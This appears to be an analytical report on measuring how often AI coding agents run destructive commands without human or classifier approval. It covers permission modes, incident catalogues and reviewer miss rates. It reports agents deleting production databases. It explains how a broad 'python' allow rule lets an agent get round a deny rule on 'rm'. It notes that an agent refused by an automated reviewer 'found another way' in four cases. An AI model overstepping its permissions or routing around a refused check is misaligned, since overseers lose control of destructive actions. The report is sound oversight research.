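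| Bypass | 25 | 200 | 5,000 | 25% | 77% |

If every action is equally likely to be a destructive attempt, 77 per cent of attempts happen in bypass mode. If every session is equally likely to contain one, however long it lasts, the figure is 25 per cent. If each action in bypass mode is twice as likely to be destructive as an action outside it, perhaps because developers hand over bigger jobs there, the figure rises from 77 to 87 per cent.

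The choice between sessions and actions affects the estimate of harm. Suppose reviewers in the manual sessions stop nine in ten destructive commands. The share of destructive commands that run is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.33, if we weight by sessions. It is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.1, or about 0.79, if we weight by actions.

The tenfold gap between the two kinds of session is invented, but real sessions differ in the same direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent took about 8 actions per prompt when the user made most decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when the agent made most decisions about what to do.

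Which share an analyst should use depends on how the event rate is stated:

| Event rate | Matching share | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Share of attempts | None beyond an accurate count |
| Attempts per 1,000 actions | Share of actions | An action is equally likely to be destructive whether or not the condition holds |
| Attempts per session | Share of sessions | A session is equally likely to contain an attempt whether or not the condition holds |
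| Attempts per user per year | Share of users | Users with and without the condition make equally many attempts |

The assumptions in the last two rows are hard to believe for bypass mode. A company that can count attempts separately in each deployment class doesn't need them, since each class then has its own event rate.

The share of attempts is the most direct measure, but attempts are rare. If a company records 20 in a year and finds that the agent could reach a production credential in 2 of them, the estimate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 30 per cent. The company could instead check for credentials at every deletion command, including harmless ones that clear out temporary files. Finding them in 200 of 2,000 such commands would narrow the interval to between 9 and 11 per cent. However, that figure describes routine deletions, which may happen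 in safer environments than dangerous ones, so it is worth calculating both figures and comparing them. An agent that tries the same deletion four times in a minute provides only one observation of the credential.

### What each kind of data can estimate

No single source covers every condition. The last column of this table gives the direction in which each source probably errs.

| Source | What it can estimate | What it leaves out | Probable bias |
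|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor telemetry | Share of sessions or actions in each mode | Other vendors' agents, and anything outside the vendor's view | Could run either way |
| Settings files in public repositories | Permissions that teams choose to share | Private companies and personal settings | Too few permissive settings |
| Public session logs | Actions per session and types of command | Private code and abandoned sessions | Too few production credentials |
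| Surveys | Habits that no log records, across vendors | People who don't answer, and how much each person uses agents | Too much care by reviewers |
| A company's own scans | Most conditions, in its own sessions | Machines and tools the company doesn't know about | Too safe |
| Experiments | How often a check fails once a bad command reaches it | Real stakes, and how often the situation arises | Could run either way |
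| Incident catalogues | Which conditions can matter | Harmless attempts and unreported harm | Too many striking failures |

Vendors have the most data on permission modes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two samples. The Claude Code sample contains whole sessions, but from a single product used mainly for programming. The other sample comes from the public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it studied 998,481 individual tool calls. It warns that sampling by call over-represents deployments that make many calls, but this weighting is correct for an analyst who measures event rates per action.

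These data could overstate or understate human oversight. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved in each tool call, and Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none, which makes oversight look more common than it is. But customers may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see, which would make oversight look rarer than it is. The study of 400,000 sessions also leaves out non-interactive use, in which no user exchanges prompts with the agent. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, so the omission probably makes unattended work look rarer than it is. A vendor can see which mode a session uses, but it usually can't tell whether a password opens a production database or whether last night's backup could be restored.

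Broad permissions appear much less often in files from public repositories, the online folders where developers share code, than among active users of Claude Code. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 public agent setups and found that 67 of them, or 2.5 per cent, let the agent run any shell command, or a broad class of programs, without asking. Among the 533 setups with the relevant type of component, the share was 12.6 per cent. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule of this kind in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

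Part of the gap comes from comparing repositories with users, since someone with ten projects may have a broad rule in only one. But much of it probably comes from where the settings are stored. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the program saves the approval in a personal file that it keeps out of the shared repository. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has also ignored settings in project files that would turn on bypass mode. The files researchers can collect therefore largely omit the settings that matter most.

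Other work on public repositories has similar gaps. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate that a fifth of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the published code. They add that the finished code seldom shows how closely anyone supervised the agent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 10,008 repositories, but its main finding on permissions, a share below 1 per cent, is based on only 31 confirmed cases.

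Session logs show what agents did as well as what their settings allowed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had opted in to public logging, and *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls, nearly all by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. An analyst could use either to count deletion commands per session. But both cover public projects, where agents can probably reach live customer databases less often than they can when working on a company's private code.

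Baumann and colleagues also show how to estimate the effect of missing sessions. Their sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, which they calculated would drop to 58.6 if a further 20 per cent of all sessions had been abandoned and each scored zero. The same method can set limits on how often a condition occurs. If 25 per cent of recorded sessions use bypass mode and a tenth of all sessions are missing, the true share lies between 22.5 per cent, if none of the missing sessions used it, and 32.5 per cent, if all of them did.

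Surveys can reach users of every vendor's agents and ask about habits that leave no trace. But they count people, so someone who starts one session a month has the same weight as someone who runs agents all day. Recruitment can also distort the result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 70 per cent of developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The paper suggests that heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. A survey that recruited through discussions of AI accidents would then overestimate careless approval.

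Most surveys probably err the other way and overstate care, because people like to describe themselves as careful. In the April 2026 survey behind Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), respondents said agents at work were mostly monitored, but monitoring can mean anything from reading each command to glancing at the result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how code reviewers intended to work and how they actually worked.

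A company's own scans are the best source for its own estimate, provided they measure the settings in force and not just what a file contains. Kapner and colleagues' scanner wrongly flagged rules that let agents use `find`, a file-search program. `find` can also run other commands and delete files, but Claude Code still asks before those uses. A second program written to check the scanner contained the same error, and correcting the error removed 62 findings. A file scan can also miss risks, because a developer can turn on bypass mode for one session with a launch option that leaves nothing in any settings file. The people hardest to scan, such as contractors on their own laptops, may also have the loosest settings, so a scan of managed machines tends to make the company look safer than it is.

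Experiments can provide a large number of dangerous commands with known outcomes, which ordinary logs rarely contain. In one study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. This measures how often reviewers miss such a command, but not how often one reaches a reviewer in real use, because Anthropic showed one to every tester. It's also unclear whether the measured miss rate is too high or too low. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose.

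### The Agent Incident Registry

Catalogues of accidents seem to offer what the other sources lack, because in every harmful event they record, the conditions coincided with real damage. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and news reports, and merged 115 duplicates among the 602 candidates they found. Each record has a source they could retrieve and a quotation that established what happened. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked such support. One record can stand for a single deletion or for a campaign with thousands of victims.

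One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second reviewer checked all of them. Because the reviewer could see the curator's labels, Kumar and colleagues don't report how often two people would independently agree. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. It also records how each event became public. "In the wild" means an actual or attempted attack, and "safety failure" means something went wrong without an attacker. "Responsible disclosure" covers product flaws that someone reported, and "research demonstration" covers tests led by researchers.

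| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. The statistical interval is 20 to 29 per cent, but it widens to 15 to 38 per cent when Kumar and colleagues allow for many records coming from the same websites. Removing the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40 per cent. Because the share depends so heavily on a few websites, it describes this collection of records and should not be read as a measure of how dangerous it is to run an agent.

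The same problem affects the registry's figures on harm by level of autonomy. Harm appears in 8 per cent of records for assistants, 8 per cent for agents that needed approval, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues do not treat these figures as proof that approval prevents harm, and their detailed counts show why. The next table groups the four kinds of disclosure into two.

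| Autonomy | All records | In the wild and safety failures | Disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 harmful (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needed approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Harm is almost universal in some types of disclosure and almost absent in others, whatever the level of autonomy. The overall shares differ mainly because 23 of the 25 records for approval-based agents come from product flaws and research tests, where harm is rare, while more than half of the fully autonomous records come from accidents and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent. Even these figures could easily change, because the approval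 group has so few accidents.

The registry also has no denominators, because it doesn't record how many sessions each type of agent ran or which destructive commands a reviewer refused. The same 25 records might result whether approval prevents nearly all harm or almost none.

The registry has even larger gaps for the conditions in the harm formula. The agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources don't establish whether a safeguard held. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) attribute such gaps to reliance on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's activity logs. They want developers and the organisations that deploy agents to keep those logs and give them to investigators on request.

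The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every InjecAgent test begins with an instruction planted by an attacker, but the registry includes 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. A company that relied only on tests like InjecAgent's would never test for an accident like the one at Replit, which is in the registry.

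### From a catalogue to a probability

A catalogue could still contribute to an estimate if someone knew how common the condition was among all attempts. Let H mean that an attempt ends in harm and C that the condition holds. Bayes' rule gives:

P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / P(C)

Writing the same equation for attempts without the condition and dividing one by the other removes P(H), the overall chance of harm, which no catalogue contains:

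P(H | C) / P(H | not C) = [P(C | H) / P(not C | H)] ÷ [P(C) / P(not C)]

The left side is how many times more likely harm is when the condition holds. The first bracket could be estimated from a catalogue of harmful events, but the second requires data on how often the condition holds among all attempts.

The result depends heavily on that base rate. Of the registry's 81 harmful records in the main population, 32 involve fully autonomous agents and 49 don't, so the first bracket is 32/49, or 0.65. If fully autonomous agents made 25 per cent of all attempts, the second bracket would be 0.33, and harm would be twice as likely when an agent is fully autonomous as when it isn't. If they made 77 per cent, the second bracket would be 3.3, and harm would be a fifth as likely. In the invented company above, fully autonomous agents account for 25 per cent of sessions and 77 per cent of actions, so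 choosing the wrong unit could reverse the conclusion.

The base rate must also use the same definitions and cover the same dates as the catalogue. The registry codes the Replit agent as semi-autonomous, even though it ran commands without individual approval, so the share of sessions in bypass mode would be the wrong comparison for "fully autonomous". Agent use has also grown too quickly for one month's figure to represent several years of accidents. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents using agents at work every day rose from 14 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent in April 2026.

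Selective reporting adds an error that the base rate can't fix. A catalogue contains only harm that somebody reported, so its first bracket is too large by this factor:

r = P(reported | H and C) / P(reported | H and not C)

If harm by a fully autonomous agent is twice as likely to become public, r is 2, and the apparent doubling of risk in the 25 per cent case disappears. If it is half as likely to become public, the true risk ratio in that case is about 4. Either is plausible, because an agent that wipes a database on its own makes a better news story than an employee who approved the same command, but a company that let agents run unsupervised has more reason to keep quiet. Estimating r would require comparing the publicly known events with a list of harmful events that doesn't depend on publicity, such as insurance claims or the complete logs of several companies.

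## How often agents run without human approval

Interpreting a catalogue of accidents requires a base rate. Several organisations have published figures for one condition, the absence of human approval. The figures range from about one in five to more than three in five, largely because the organisations count different things.

### Four situations that people call "unattended"

An agent may run "unattended" because it never asks for approval, because someone approved a whole type of command in advance, because a program checks its actions in place of a person, or because nobody is at the screen.

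| Situation | What happens to a deletion command | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No approval asked | It runs at once | The permission mode: bypass in Claude Code, Full Access in OpenAI's Codex, Run Everything in Cursor |
| Standing approval | It runs if it matches a rule that someone saved earlier | Allow rules in settings files |
| Automated check | A classifier or a second agent allows or blocks it | The permission mode: auto in Claude Code, Auto-review in Codex and Cursor |
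| Nobody watching | It depends on the mode and the rules | How the session started, and how long ago anyone last typed |

The last row can overlap with any of the others. A developer may run an agent in bypass mode while reading its output, ready to interrupt. A script may start Claude Code with nobody present, yet that session can be stricter than one someone is watching. According to Anthropic's documentation, scripted runs now start in manual mode unless someone chooses another. If an action needs approval and no rule or program grants it, Claude Code blocks the action.

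Claude Code can also treat commands differently within the same mode. In bypass mode, it still stops for a few dangerous deletions. Accept Edits mode lets the agent delete files anywhere in the project folder with the shell command `rm`, as well as edit them. In auto mode, most edits to files in that folder skip the classifier. Overwriting a file can be destructive, so a single auto-mode session may contain both checked and unchecked attempts at destructive actions.

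Claude Code can export a log entry for each permission decision, and Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* lists the possible sources of a decision. The value `user_temporary` usually means that a person approved the action. The value `config` means that Claude Code decided without prompting the user. This could be because of bypass mode, a saved rule, company policy or a harmless tool, and the entry doesn't record which applied. To separate the situations in the table, an analyst also needs to know the mode and the rules in force.

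### Claude Code before auto mode

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how often people let Claude Code run with no manual approval ("full auto-approve"). The data cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Claude Code started in manual mode at the time, so these users had changed the setting themselves.

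Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests that people come to trust the agent. Some of the rise may instead reflect who becomes a heavy user. The study appeared five months after the sign-up cut-off, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. People who use the agent that much may have preferred to skip approvals from the start, and comparing newer users with more experienced ones can't separate the two explanations.

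Heavy users account for a disproportionate share of sessions. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 90 newcomers each run 10 sessions a month and 10 veterans each run 150. If newcomers auto-approve 20 per cent of their sessions and veterans 40 per cent, the average rate across users is 22 per cent, but 32.5 per cent of all sessions run without approval.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn in this study runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It argues that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but doesn't require approving every action.

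That argument is convincing for work that goes wrong gradually. Grigorev stopped his agent while it was still creating duplicate resources. The argument is much weaker for a deletion. A single command deleted PocketOS's production volume in nine seconds. People also interrupt for many reasons unrelated to danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. An analyst should therefore not count possible interruptions as a protection layer without evidence that people interrupt in time.

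Turn lengths give a rough idea of how often users walk away. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most users were probably still at the screen. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and a user could easily have left the desk during one of those.

### Human involvement on the public API

From its sample of 998,481 public API tool calls, the same study estimated that:

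- 80 per cent of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73 per cent had a human involved in some way.
- 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it found none. If the estimates are upper bounds, at least 27 per cent of calls had no human involvement visible to Anthropic.

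Involvement is also a much looser standard than approval. As an example of why involvement is hard to classify, the study cites transcripts that contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating or analysing them. Even a person who is directing the agent may never see the command that deletes something. The 73 per cent therefore can't be used as the share of deletions that a person approves.

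The 0.8 per cent of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 in the sample, but this is not a count of attempted destructive actions. An email can't be unsent but destroys no data, while deleting a database with a good backup is destructive but reversible. The overall percentages also don't show how many of those 8,000 calls involved a human. Anywhere from none to all of them could fall within the 27 per cent without a human, and the study found that autonomy varies with the kind of task.

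### Claude Code in June 2026

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published three newer figures on how people had set up Claude Code.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | Whether the mode changes later, and how much the agent does |
| 62% | Users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | How often they did so, and for which commands |
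| 49.5% | Active command-line users who have written an allow rule for shell commands | Whether the rule covers the command that does the damage |

The 25 per cent figure is the most useful for an estimate because it describes sessions rather than people's histories. The 62 per cent figure includes both people who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a harmless test command and people who run everything in bypass mode.

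The 25 per cent figure is not directly comparable with February's 40 per cent, so the difference doesn't show that users had become more cautious. The February figure covers the most experienced users and counts full auto-approval rather than the mode in which a session starts. By June, users also had auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced as a research preview and Willison (2026) reviewed on his blog on 24 March. Some people who would otherwise have chosen bypass mode may have used auto mode instead.

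### Why permission to run Python is permission to run anything

Of the users in the June figures, 5 per cent had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had a rule such as `Bash(python:*)` or `Bash(node:*)`. Anthropic describes rules of the second kind as essentially equivalent to allowing everything.

The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any command that begins with `python`. The agent can therefore write and run a Python program that deletes a folder, sends a request to a hosting company or starts any other command on the machine. Even if another rule forbids `rm`, the agent can get the same result as `rm -rf data` with a one-line Python program, because the command that Claude Code compares with the rule starts with `python`. Node creates the same problem because it runs JavaScript programs.

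On the plainest reading, the 5 and 43 per cent are shares of all active users. Together they nearly equal the 49.5 per cent who wrote shell rules, so almost everyone who wrote a shell rule would have written a very broad one. That is a little surprising, since many developers need only a narrow rule for running tests. If Anthropic instead meant shares of the people with rules, about 24 per cent of active users would have broad rules. The share of users with shell rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace it would have reached 100 per cent within a year, so the growth must slow at some point.

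Some Codex users write the same kind of rule. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report, without giving a percentage, that "a sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* advises against such rules because they often remove the boundary that the automated reviewer is meant to guard.

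### UpGuard's scan of published settings

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 personal Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Of these files, 22.2 per cent let the agent run `rm` with any arguments without asking for approval, and only 1.1 per cent contained any deny rule.

| Permission | Share of files | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Searching for files, with options to delete them or run other commands |
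| `rm` | 22.2% | Deleting files |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Sending requests to web services |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Publishing changes to a shared repository |
| `python` | 14.5% | Running any Python program |
| `node` | 14.4% | Running any JavaScript program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Running any shell command |

The sample has a serious selection problem because, as UpGuard acknowledges, developers normally keep this file out of their repositories, and the scan covers only people who published theirs. They may be less experienced or less careful than other developers, and many may be working on hobby projects where they have little to lose. The sample may well overstate how common permissive rules are, unlike a sample of settings that teams share on purpose.

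UpGuard sometimes describes its files as users, although one person can publish files for several projects. The 1.1 per cent figure probably understates how common protection is, because a developer's deny rules may be in a settings file that applies to all projects or in one that an employer manages. Kapner and colleagues found that Claude Code still asks before `find` deletes anything or runs another command, so the figure for `find` may also overstate the danger.

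For a company worried about its production database, `curl` may matter more than `rm`. `rm` deletes files wherever the agent's shell is running, usually on a developer's own machine. An agent with a token like the one at PocketOS could use `curl` to send a deletion request to the hosting company, and about as many files allowed `curl` as allowed `rm`.

### After the default changed

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late September, the change reached the remaining plans and the cloud providers that resell Claude, according to the release list in Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

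Claude Code starts each session in the mode set by a launch option or, if there is none, by the settings files. It uses the built-in default only if neither sets a mode. A developer who had already set bypass mode therefore stays in it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. Anthropic also makes exceptions to the default. For example, sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that have applied its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

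The main effect was therefore probably to move people from manual mode to auto mode. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode, which was 25 per cent, may have changed much less. It has probably fallen somewhat, because auto mode removes the constant prompts that push people towards bypass mode. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it had adopted auto mode for that reason.

For the other 75 per cent of sessions, an estimate made in June may now be too high or too low. If it assumed that a person approved each command, it used a human reviewer's miss rate, but a classifier's miss rate now applies. The phrase "without human approval" is also a much weaker warning than it was in February, when a session without approvals usually had no check at all. Today such a session may have a classifier.

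The new default also affects what an analyst can infer from a settings file. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, so those commands go to the classifier. The rules stay in the file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A developer who switches to manual mode to be more careful could therefore remove the only check on Python commands, because the old rule lets them run without asking.

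Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its October update gives a breakdown of modes after the change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That is consistent with a large move away from manual approval, but it doesn't show how many sessions use each mode. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone there uses auto mode, though few other companies are likely to resemble Anthropic.

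### Codex, Cursor and scheduled agents

One Codex setting controls its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. A separate setting controls when Codex must ask for approval, such as before leaving the sandbox. At first, users could either approve these requests themselves or choose Full Access, which removes the restrictions. In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether to approve the requests.

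Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that OpenAI's own staff used in the Codex desktop app came from sessions in Auto-review. Long sessions use more tokens, so this figure can't be converted into a share of sessions. Staff at an AI company are also unusual users. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found another way in 4 of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

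In that snapshot, 93 per cent of actions ran without review, but the sandbox limited what they could do. In the default configuration, a command to delete a hosted database would go for review because it needs network access, but a command to delete a file in a folder where the agent may write would not. Analysts can learn little about risk from the share of Codex actions that run without approval unless they also know what the sandbox allows.

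*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the larger study of Codex, analysed usage up to June 2026, but its main text doesn't divide usage by approval setting. It does report how many agents people run at once, which is a rough guide to how closely anyone can watch them. In the week before 11 June, about 67 per cent of users on business accounts never ran two agents at the same time, compared with 11 per cent of OpenAI's staff. Nearly 29 per cent of the staff ran five or more together at some point. Staff at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day. Spread over 16 waking hours, that is an average of more than four agents at once, too many for one person to read each command.

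Cursor had made its own version of Auto-review the default by June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the documentation. Cursor's *Run modes* describes the alternatives. An allowlist lets only approved commands run without asking, and Run Everything has no sandbox or classifier. Cursor's documentation doesn't report how many people use each mode. A default is weak evidence of usage, because 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions were in bypass mode when the default was still manual.

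None of these figures covers GitHub's Copilot, and none is specific to agents that run on a schedule or in the background. Anthropic's session figures cover only interactive use, and Johnston and colleagues exclude batch scripts from their running times. Anthropic's API sample probably includes some scheduled agents, but the study doesn't report them separately. The 25 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate for agents that a company runs overnight.

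### Measuring an organisation's own share

An organisation can do better with its own logs. The steps below use Claude Code as the main example.

1. **Choose a period with stable defaults.** For Claude Code, that means starting no earlier than October 2026. Record the software version, and don't combine months from before and after a change.
2. **Collect logs from every machine.** Administrators can turn on logging centrally, but Anthropic warns that a developer can still disable part of it unless the administrator locks that setting too. Compare the people in the logs with the people who have accounts.
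3. **Find the deletion commands.** Claude Code omits the text of commands from its logs unless an administrator turns on an option to include it. The text may contain passwords, so restrict who can read it. Keep the entries for refused commands as well, because they are also attempts.
4. **Record the mode at each command.** The standard log notes when the mode changes, so a session that stays in one mode leaves no such entry. A hook, a small script that Claude Code runs at set points, can record it. According to belljun3395, in *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec*, hooks receive the current mode, though not at the start of a session. That list of modes omits auto, so test the hook in an auto-mode session first.
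5. **Put each command in one class.** Look at the mode before the rules, since allow rules have no effect in bypass mode. In scripted runs, a match with a saved rule can appear in the log as `user_permanent` or `user_temporary`, as though a person had just approved it.
6. **Mark the sessions that nobody was watching.** Scripts and schedules are easy to identify from how the session started. For interactive sessions, Claude Code counts keyboard activity separately from the time the agent spends working. Long stretches of work without typing suggest that the user was away, though some people watch without typing.

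*Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a Codex log entry for each tool decision and a field for how the session began. The analyst also needs the sandbox and approval settings. OpenAI's usage dashboard is less suitable. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer found that automated reviews made up a surprisingly large part of 12,092 turns in a month, but one session can trigger many reviews, so that proportion isn't the share of sessions in Auto-review.

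A single audit of settings is also unreliable, because users can change a setting without noticing. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user complained that the editor kept returning to Auto-review. A reply explained that the box for approving a command included a pre-ticked option to switch modes, so the user had been changing the setting with each approval.

The results for an invented company with 400 deletion commands in a month might look like this:

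| What decided whether the command ran | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: bypass mode | 120 | 30% |
| A saved rule, in manual mode | 60 | 15% |
| A saved rule or automatic approval of edits, in auto mode | 30 | 7.5% |
| The classifier | 150 | 37.5% |
| A person | 40 | 10% |

This company could truthfully report that 30 per cent of its deletion commands ran in bypass mode, that 52.5 per cent had no check when they ran, or that 90 per cent ran without a person approving them individually. The harm formula uses the 52.5 per cent, plus the share of the other commands that the classifier and the reviewers wrongly let through. If attempted destructive actions follow the same pattern as these deletion commands, the factor for protection layers is at least 0.525, however good the classifier and the reviewers are.

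## How much a human at the approval prompt catches

In manual mode the protection layer is a person, so the harm formula must include the probability that this person approves a destructive command. The prompt is meant to stop such commands, but when Anthropic tested 1,053 people, they approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw.

### The planted command

Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them which behaviour the study measured. One permission prompt in each coding session showed a dangerous command, but only the prompt's text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

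The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
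| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, which is below their average catch rate. Having a tester check commands after the classifier would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110.

Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The decline could reflect fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them fastest from the start. Either way, a destructive command that comes late in a long manual session has about a 95 per cent chance of approval, and the 86 per cent average depends on when the planted commands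 appeared.

Developers protecting their own customers' data may catch more than these testers, who had nothing to lose. But they may also miss some commands the testers would have caught, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and real ones often look harmless. `npm run db:push` looked routine at Replit, and Grigorev agreed to `terraform destroy` because he misunderstood what it would delete.

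Anthropic also sells the classifier, and it published these results to justify making auto mode the default. It doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they favoured the classifier. Willison accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but noted that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the commands through. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too wide for a modest bias to explain, but the exact figures are less reliable than the ranking.

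### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had already flagged these sessions, and all came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the ten-point severity scale, deleting rows from a production database scores 7. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

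These are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally dangerous. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which do serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 10. If it also flags 150 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares are 10 in 160 (6.3 per cent) and 10 in 417 (2.4 per cent). Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many there were in total, so the difference could still come from flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode.

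The users had also chosen their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work. Manual mode applies broad allow rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which auto mode suspends, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. The comparison weakly suggests that auto mode is safer in practice, but it can't be used to estimate the miss rate of human reviewers.

### Approval rates and attention

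Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex. The planted-command study supports that, but the approval rate by itself doesn't. It depends on three quantities:

approval rate = (1 − d) × s + d × m

The harm formula uses m, the share of dangerous prompts that reviewers approve, but m barely affects the overall approval rate when dangerous prompts are rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers approve 97 per cent of the safe ones. A reviewer who catches every dangerous prompt then approves 96.9 per cent of all prompts, and one who catches none approves 97.0 per cent.

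Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse. This makes inattention a more likely explanation for the 3 per cent rejection rate for commands, but doesn't establish it, because even an attentive user may have less reason to reject a command. A plan contains many choices that a developer might want to change, whereas a command may only list the files in a folder. The 39 per cent rate also doesn't show that users reject the dangerous plans.

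### What developers report about their own habits

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67 per cent of the other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore poor evidence that someone also reads permission prompts.

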